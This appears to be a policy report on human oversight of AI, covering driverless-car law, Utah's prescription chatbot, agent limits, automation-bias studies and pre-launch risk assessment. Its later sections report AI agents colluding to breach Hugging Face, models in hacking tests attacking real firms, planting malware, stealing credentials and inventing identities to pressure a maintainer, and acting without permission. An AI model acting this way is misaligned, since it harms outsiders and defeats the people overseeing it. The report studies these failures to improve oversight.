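Under the Act, the government may require the company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it gives to regulators, which is a narrower duty than answering for the risk itself. If the company withholds safety information or gives false information, the nominated person is also guilty of an offence unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. British bankers are better protected, because in their case the burden of proof is on the regulator.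 A nominated person who passes on honest evidence that a car is mediocre has done nothing wrong, and the minister decides whether the car is safe enough.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, proposed holding the vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. This is stricter than Waymo's benchmark of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The department decided against an even higher standard, partly because that would delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them. RAND's argument for early introduction, or one very like it, has therefore influenced a public standard.

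The law firm CMS expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, Uber and the British company Wayve started a robotaxi service in London in September 2026 with a licensed driver in each car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars run under ordinary minicab rules, which require a human driver, and that nobody had yet used the permit route that opened in May for driverless services.

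A safety driver may make a robotaxi safer, but also makes it less clear who pays after a crash. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a car that was driving itself compensates the victim without anyone having to prove negligence. The law firm Anthony Gold doubts that this applies when a safety driver has to monitor the car (*Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?*, 2026). If it doesn't, a pedestrian hit by a supervised taxi might have to prove that someone, perhaps the driver, was careless, while one hit by a fully driverless taxi would not.

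### Utah plans to withdraw doctors in stages

A regulator can remove people gradually. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which a chatbot made by the start-up Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients still need a doctor for a new prescription.

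The chatbot checks that the patient has a valid prescription and asks about symptoms, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds nothing wrong, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. According to Medical Economics (2026), it should defer to a clinician when it detects something unusual or is uncertain.

According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the chatbot may renew drugs in the class by itself, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. The analysis that counted 192 drugs mentions only the first 250 patients, which would mean far fewer reviews. Either way, the number of completed cases determines when supervision is reduced. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

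Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of 1,000 requests, that would mean 720 recommended renewals and about 65 disagreements. If doctors reviewed only a 10% sample and disagreed at the same rate, they would see six or seven of those 65 cases, and about 58 would go through unreviewed. Many of the disagreements may be minor, and the doctor may sometimes be wrong. The five-month sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it, so the state has started an independent review.

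Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's commerce department, approved the pilot under a scheme that lets officials waive state laws for promising AI products. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that five AI specialists oversee it, none of them a doctor. The head of the state's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues learned of it from the news. Eleven board members wrote to the state asking it to halt the pilot, because automatic renewals can lead to missed side effects and drug interactions.

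The state refused. *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, defends the pilot as a way to make care cheaper and easier to get. That benefit is real for someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and cannot get an appointment. A fair comparison would count the harm from missed doses as well as from bad renewals. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the chatbot should need access to patients' existing health records, a question that would have been easier to settle before the launch.

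As of July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although the company expected to end this soon. The staged plan is sensible in principle because it gathers evidence while a person can still prevent mistakes. It would be more convincing if the move to a 10% sample depended on how often and how seriously doctors disagreed with the system, and if someone with medical training had to approve the move for each class of drug.

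### Agents and Article 14

A doctor can review a prescription renewal as a single decision, but an AI agent may search files, write messages, make payments and change records to carry out one instruction. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes oversight in which a person interprets an output and can override it. That works for a suitability score that a recruiter reads before acting, but many of an agent's actions will have taken effect before anyone works out their combined result.

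*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approves every reply, she loses most of the time she hoped to save, but if she looks only at weekly patterns, she may find out on Friday that the agent sent unpublished results to a journalist on Monday.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly because it assumes systems that stay much the same after launch and affect the world through human users. It adds that many agents are not high-risk under the Act, so the oversight requirements in Article 14 do not apply to them. A company could give an agent control of its customer accounts without having to provide the oversight required for a tool that ranks CVs.

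### Limits set before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the person in charge writes down the rules, constraints and values that the agent must respect, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards, they inspect its records and revise the instructions. Managers have long delegated work to people this way, but employees pick up unstated expectations over years of work and can explain how they understood an instruction. An agent needs those expectations spelled out.

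Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop could limit the agent's tools, so that it can read orders and issue refunds but cannot change customers' bank details. It could cap each refund at $50, but it also needs a cap on the total, say $3,000 a day, after which the agent stops and a person checks what happened. Without the second cap, a fraudster who has learned to manipulate the agent could get it to issue 2,000 refunds of $50 in an hour, losing the shop $100,000. The shop could also require a person's approval for anything the agent cannot undo, such as deleting an account. A person might then approve ten actions a day and have time to think about each.

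Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment that shows why such limits matter. Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, and Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better at Anthropic but lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. A rule against selling below cost would have stopped some of this, and requiring approval for any item worth over $100 would probably have prevented the PlayStation giveaway.

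Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents recommends the same combination of advance limits and points at which a person must approve an action. How well this works depends mostly on where those points are set. A clerk who had to approve every payment would soon approve them without reading, but if approval were required only above $1 million, a person might never review one.

Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets the limits must answer for what the agent does, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, which does not depend on blame. Their argument also makes the decision before launch more important. They think that setting limits in advance arguably counts as oversight under Article 14, but they want it to supplement real-time intervention, because an agent that reaches a limit still needs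 to hand the problem to a person.

Limits set in advance cover only what somebody thought of, and they work only if the agent cannot get round them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got round theirs. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. No person had decided that they should work together. A written rule would not have prevented this, so the agent must be unable to change the barriers.

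### Taking the work back

Even people who accept the performance argument may worry about a system that starts to fail after years of doing well. People who no longer practise a skill may lose it, though the next section covers how much. A Utah doctor who checks one renewal in ten, and otherwise sees only the patients the chatbot passes on, would have fewer ordinary cases to compare with the unusual ones. The danger is limited there because doctors still write the first prescription. It would be greater in a benefits office that had stopped training claims officers.

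Authority can be as hard to recover as skill. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone might have intervened, they lacked either the legal authority or the technical means, and for AI agents it was mostly the technical means. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, since a system that someone stops in time may never cause a reportable incident. But Perez also examined 40 laws and other instruments on AI and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven.

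Stopping one part of an agent system may leave the rest running. Hugging Face detected and ended the July attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. A stop button in the refund agent's control panel would not stop payment orders the agent had already sent to a bank.

Governments can make authority easier to recover by keeping some of it. Utah's waivers last between one and three years, so someone has to decide again whether to continue them, and the British minister can suspend a car's authorisation without the company's agreement. Utah's medical board could not make either kind of decision, so it could only write a letter.

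A system is also harder to stop once people depend on it. California could ban Waymo from freeways within a week of the November incidents partly because passengers could take a slower route or a taxi with a driver. If most people in Los Angeles had given up their cars and most taxi drivers had found other work, the same order would have stranded much of the city, and officials would have had a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

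## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Suppose a benefits tool makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. An official checks every decision, catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,800 correct results. That leaves 140 of the tool's errors and adds 196 new ones. Review raises the total number of errors from 200 to 336, just as it raised the total in the earlier example of 1,000 claims.

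### When review removes more errors than it adds

The same sum works for any system. Call its error rate e, the share of errors the reviewer catches d, and the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns f. Review reduces the number of errors only if

d × e > f × (1 − e).

Human review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers remove more errors than they add by overriding correct outputs. At an error rate of 2%, the system produces 49 correct outputs for every error, so the share of errors that reviewers catch has to be more than 49 times the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override.

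A more accurate tool makes this harder. The table shows how often a reviewer who catches 30% of errors can overturn a correct result before the review does more harm than good.

| Tool's error rate | Correct results per error | Highest tolerable false-override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 2% | 49 | 0.61% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.15% |

A reviewer who wrongly overturns 1% of correct results improves the first tool's results but worsens those of the other two, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. That skill may also decline, since someone who sees one error in 200 cases gets little practice at spotting them.

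The formula assumes a yes-or-no decision, where overturning a wrong answer produces the right one. When there are more than two options, a reviewer can notice an error without fixing it. For example, a triage nurse might move a patient from level 4 to level 3 when the patient needed level 1. For these decisions, the reviewer has to do better than the formula implies.

Telling the official to be more suspicious would not help. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which proposes a framework for effective oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer gathers clues until the evidence seems strong enough to intervene. A reviewer who demands less evidence catches more errors but also wrongly overturns more correct results. In the standard model, which assumes that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, the official could raise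 the detection rate from 30% to 60% only by overturning about 10% of correct results. The total would then rise to about 1,070 errors. With the evidence threshold that minimizes total errors, the official would hardly ever intervene and would cut the 200 errors to about 197. To do much better, the official needs better evidence or more skill in reading it.

The comparison so far counts every error equally, which is often wrong. If fixing an error prevents harm C and spoiling a correct result causes harm K, review is worthwhile when d × e × C exceeds f × (1 − e) × K. Suppose the official may only turn refusals into approvals, and makes the same 60 corrections and 196 mistakes. If a wrongful refusal does $5,000 of harm and a wrong payment costs $1,000, the corrections prevent $300,000 of harm and the mistakes cost $196,000. Review is now worthwhile, before counting the official's salary, even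 though it increases the number of errors. This supports rules like California's, which require a clinician for refusals of care but not for approvals. But someone has to decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrong payment, and in this example it must be more than about 3.3 times as harmful for review to be worthwhile.

### Averages from hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. The researchers extracted 370 comparisons and expressed them as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

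People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of this evidence concerns something close to review.

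In one set of experiments, people got the same kind of AI help with two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. If that is right, human review will become less useful as systems get better at a task than the people checking them.

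Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. This gave some reason to hope that newer systems would work better with people.

The latest evidence does not support that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, up to 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The interval includes the 2024 figure, so the result does not show that the problem has grown.

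AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this second analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The results also differ so much between experiments that readers can infer little from the average about any particular hospital or benefits office.

Still, both analyses suggest that a department is right to give its officials software, but should doubt that adding officials helps when the software already outperforms them. Where the law forbids letting software decide alone, only the comparison with unaided people matters, and people using software usually do better than people without it. Neither analysis can show whether reviewers prevent rare disasters, because a single catastrophic error barely changes an average score.

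### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has produced much of the recent evidence. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to diagnose written cases with or without OpenAI's language model GPT-4. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%.

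That trial tested whether doctors benefit from good advice. To test whether they catch bad advice, researchers have to add errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

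The doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where the second group also received sound advice, the gap came entirely from the other three cases and would have been about 28 points on those. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

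The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help that the second group did not get, rather than damage from the wrong advice. But the trial does show that trained doctors failed to correct many of the errors, which is what matters for oversight.

A study of mammograms, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers made up the ratings, the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, and no hospital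 would knowingly use a product that was wrong that often.

Clinicians don't always defer to AI advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, found that participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted those less on average than the correct ones. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall and more on its correct advice than on its incorrect advice. The dermatologists were specialists looking at images in their own field, whereas the nurses may have had no quick way to check what the software recommended.

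### Recruiters and lenders who were warned about discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would stop a system from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, such as adding up numbers for five minutes, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

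About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" system that took both into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade.

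The professionals followed the discriminatory system as much as the fair one. Those working without either system favoured women, those using the fair system favoured neither sex, and those using the discriminatory system favoured men. The fair system did not reduce bias over nationality.

Yet the professionals did not defer much to either system. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Biased advice still influenced the professionals enough to reverse the direction of the discrimination.

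Participants in the experiment earned money for picking productive applicants but got no reward for fairness, which may have encouraged them to accept the bias. Real employers often reward staff the same way. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. A recruiter might therefore notice that a tool marks women down and let it pass, and better training in spotting bias would not change that.

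### What people do when a coding agent asks permission

Laboratory studies last an hour or two, so evidence from people's ordinary work matters too. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, can ask the user to approve each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because when errors are rare, careful and careless reviewers both approve almost everything. The official in the opening example approved 97.4% of the tool's decisions and made the results worse, while an official who judged every decision correctly would have approved 98%. Override rates in a benefits office are weak evidence for the same reason. Users of Claude Code also reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, so they evidently do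 object to some things. They may reject plans because a plan is easier to judge than a line of code and they see fewer plans.

Anthropic's experiment with planted errors is much better evidence. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

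Anthropic used these results to justify switching many users to auto mode. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, and they might have been more careful at work. The published results also don't include how often the testers or auto mode stopped safe commands. Even so, missing more than four in five clearly dangerous commands is a poor result. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

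Many users have already stopped approving each action, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks. Anthropic had seen the same trend in a February 2026 study. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of the study, adds that experienced users interrupt Claude in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. In Baum and Laux's terms, experienced users have turned from gates into switches. Their more frequent interruptions may mean better supervision, but the figures do not show whether they come at the right moments.

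*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more encouraging result among staff who screened child welfare reports in Allegheny County. A technical fault sometimes made the software display the wrong risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They probably noticed because they had other information about the family, whereas the programmers' requests and the radiologists' images offered no second source of information.

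### Skill loss in colonoscopy

A reviewer also has to stay good at the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors got worse at finding growths in the bowel after they began using AI software that points them out. According to The Hospitalist, four centres in Poland introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI before and after the software arrived.

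The doctors measured their performance by the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. HMP Global Learning Network reports that this share fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in the examinations without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the two groups of patients were alike, a 6-point drop would mean that doctors missed adenomas in 60 more patients per 1,000.

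The study was observational, and its random assignment did not cover the comparison between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop in detection rates. The study also does not show that the doctors permanently lost a skill, since they may have searched less carefully after getting used to a machine that searched with them. Either explanation would be bad for oversight. The drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers because they had expected experience to protect against it.

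The colonoscopy study measured how doctors performed without AI, and it didn't test whether they became worse at noticing what the software missed. But a hospital that plans to switch its software off after a bad month is relying on its doctors to do well without it, so it should measure their unaided performance before launch and keep measuring it afterwards.

### What helps reviewers

One randomised trial suggests that a second source of evidence helps reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors who had been trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors were also shown how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and they saw a traffic-light rating of each recommendation from three language models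 of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The gain could be small or substantial, and the trial cannot separate the traffic light's effect from the accuracy figure's. The traffic light also works only if the other models don't make the same mistake. If they do, a doctor who trusts the green light may be less likely to catch the mistake than one who had no light.

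The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but this was a correlation across very different experiments. They also may not have caught more errors, because a persuasive explanation makes people follow the AI more, which raises their score when the AI is usually right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The recruiters and lenders followed the system even though they could see that it was marking applicants down for being women.

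An explanation seems most likely to help when the reviewer can check it against something else. For example, a claims officer can look up the income figure in "Refused because income is $900,000", but has no such fact to check in "Refused because of a low overall score".

Asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the system's should stop them from anchoring on it. It also gives the organisation a record of how often seeing the output changed their minds, and in which direction. But the meta-analyses do not isolate the effect of this step, and it can only help if reviewers are reasonably accurate on their own. People who spot fake hotel reviews 55% of the time do little better than chance, so recording their guess first would add little. The step also requires reviewers to redo the system's whole job.

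Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests, which indirectly supports limiting the workload. Anthropic did not randomly assign people to short and long sessions, so those who got through more requests may have been careless from the start. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that people are generally bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. This favours asking for few approvals, as with the refund agent.

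Another option is to give the person and the machine different tasks. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work, even when their joint performance was measured against whichever was better alone. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their combined result was too uncertain to show a benefit. In the benefits office, the software could check income and residence records while an official interviews the applicant about their illness. The official would then contribute evidence that the software lacks, as the Allegheny County staff may have done.

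Planted errors are mainly a way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. They may also keep reviewers alert, because someone who knows that some cases are tests has a reason to look at all of them. Feedback on each test case would tell reviewers what they had missed, and the professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right.

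### Testing the reviewers before launch

EU law requires effective oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify how to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor might check. The cheaper one is a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have been suitably trained and told about automation bias. The other is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

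The Pakistani trial shows that meeting the checklist's training requirement doesn't ensure that doctors will catch errors. All 44 doctors had spent 20 hours learning about the limits of language models, yet their scores fell by 14 points when the model's advice was wrong.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* separates three goals of human oversight, each harder than the last, which can help an organisation decide what to test. In handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they also leave good outputs alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. A department that only needs someone to take over during a breakdown can test that with a drill. One that has told the public that officials will correct the tool's mistakes needs to know how often they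 catch those mistakes and how often they override correct outputs.

The department could meet Green's demand for evidence that review works by comparing how well officials alone, the tool alone, and officials reviewing the tool's output decide similar old claims. Researchers often leave out the tool-only test, so only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis could show whether people improved on the AI's results.

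When errors are rare, the false-override rate is harder to measure than the detection rate. If officials catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the department can be fairly confident that the true detection rate is between about 22% and 40%. If the detection rate is 30% and the tool is wrong 2% of the time, the false-override rate must stay below about 0.6% for officials to fix more errors than they introduce. To be 95% confident of that, the department would need to see officials handle about 490 correct results without overturning any.

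A test with 100 errors and 490 correct results would be too easy, though, because one case in six would be wrong and officials would quickly learn to expect errors. Keeping the errors at a realistic 2% would take 5,000 cases. At three minutes each, that is 250 hours, or 25 hours for each of ten officials. A national benefits agency could spare the time before a launch that will affect hundreds of thousands of people. A small firm probably could not, and Langer and colleagues warn that such resource-intensive tests could unduly burden providers and deployers. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment only where the checklist leaves doubt.

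Some developers already test people and software together before launch. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) used difficult simulated consultations to measure whether a voice-based assistant improved doctors' diagnoses and whether doctors relied on it too much. With simulated patients, testers can include dangerous errors without hurting anyone.

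When a test goes badly, the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* can help locate the cause. Officials may lack the relevant information, fail to notice it, or notice it and draw the wrong conclusion. They may also spot the error but lack the authority, time or willingness to act. The department could separate missed errors from those officials spotted but didn't correct by asking them to flag every case that looks wrong, even if they let the result stand. If they flag 60 of 100 planted errors but overturn only 20 of those, more training in spotting errors will do less good than finding out why they let the other 40 through.

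Discrimination is harder to test, because there is often no agreed right answer for an individual applicant, and different definitions of fairness can conflict. The Commission's researchers avoided this problem by comparing whom professionals chose across the three groups. An employer could do the same with invented applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, and compare the results with and without the tool.

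The results also go out of date. An update may replace the errors that officials had learned to recognise with new ones, and new staff may not do as well as those who took the test. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat the test, so the person who approves the launch would have to decide that too.

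## Do assessments before launch foresee harm, and does anyone refuse?

Holding someone responsible for a launch protects people only if that person can judge the risk beforehand and sometimes refuses to approve the launch. In 2026 AI developers published unusually detailed accounts of how they judged risk, including some judgements they later had to correct. Evidence about refusals is scarcer, because organisations seldom announce that they decided not to launch a system.

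### A threshold that tests could no longer rule out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy required the company to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If the model could, Anthropic had to write a case that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

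Anthropic had set scores on short research tasks in advance, so that a model well below them clearly could not do an entry-level researcher's job. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, and on one task it did more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the standard kind. The tests could therefore no longer rule out that the model could do the job, and Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions of how it handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

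On 10 February Anthropic acknowledged that it needed assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" to rule out the model having crossed the threshold. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, written to the standard that would have applied if the model had crossed the threshold, and put the risk at "very low but not negligible".

The survey was weaker evidence than its unanimous result suggests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered anything below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result.

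Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted only those five. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. Staff also read in the survey's opening line that their answers would be a main input to the decision. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change their mind, though it had only summaries of those conversations.

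METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion. It agreed partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and partly because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Public use provides good evidence, but that evidence isn't available before a launch. METR began its review on 6 March, when the model was already on sale.

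The biological weapons assessment used better measurements. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 helped participants slightly less than its predecessor had, and the resulting plans contained errors that would have made them fail. Anthropic still described its uncertainty as substantial, because it knew little about who might attempt such a weapon or which abilities they lacked. The person accepting the risk also has to guess how many people would try to use the model's help, which a trial can't measure.

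### Harm during the tests themselves

Most rules for accepting risk apply when a system goes into use. In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that models had already attacked outsiders during testing by the developers or their partners.

OpenAI had warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed about two months earlier that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the same message board. On-call staff decided the test did not have to stop. The agents later ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they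 could read 956 stored secrets.

The model that did most of this was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so no release decision would have covered it. The people on call on 27 June were the ones who accepted the risk, probably without thinking of it in those terms.

The breach led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

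Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the program in about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

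In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The executives who cleared Opus 4.6 in February therefore did not know that a version of it had already attacked real organisations. But they knew about milder behaviour of the same sort, since the company warned in its report on the model that it sometimes took risky actions without asking permission.

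The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer who maintains public software into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5 in June, so these tests could not have informed the decision to launch.

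AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do at their most capable. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

Much of this was preventable without special foresight. Anthropic or its testing partner could have checked whether the machines were connected to the internet. OpenAI could have acted on the June alert, and AISI could have reconsidered a decision it had made for weaker models. A rule requiring a named person to accept the risk before public release would not have prompted any of these steps. Requiring the same sign-off before each hacking test of a capable model, with proof that the network was closed or a reason for leaving it open, would probably have prevented Anthropic's four cases.

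The models' behaviour was harder to predict than the faulty connection. In its September assessment, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its checks before release had not predicted misconduct this serious. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved by permitted means. It has since added one. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test does not show what they would do to a real company.

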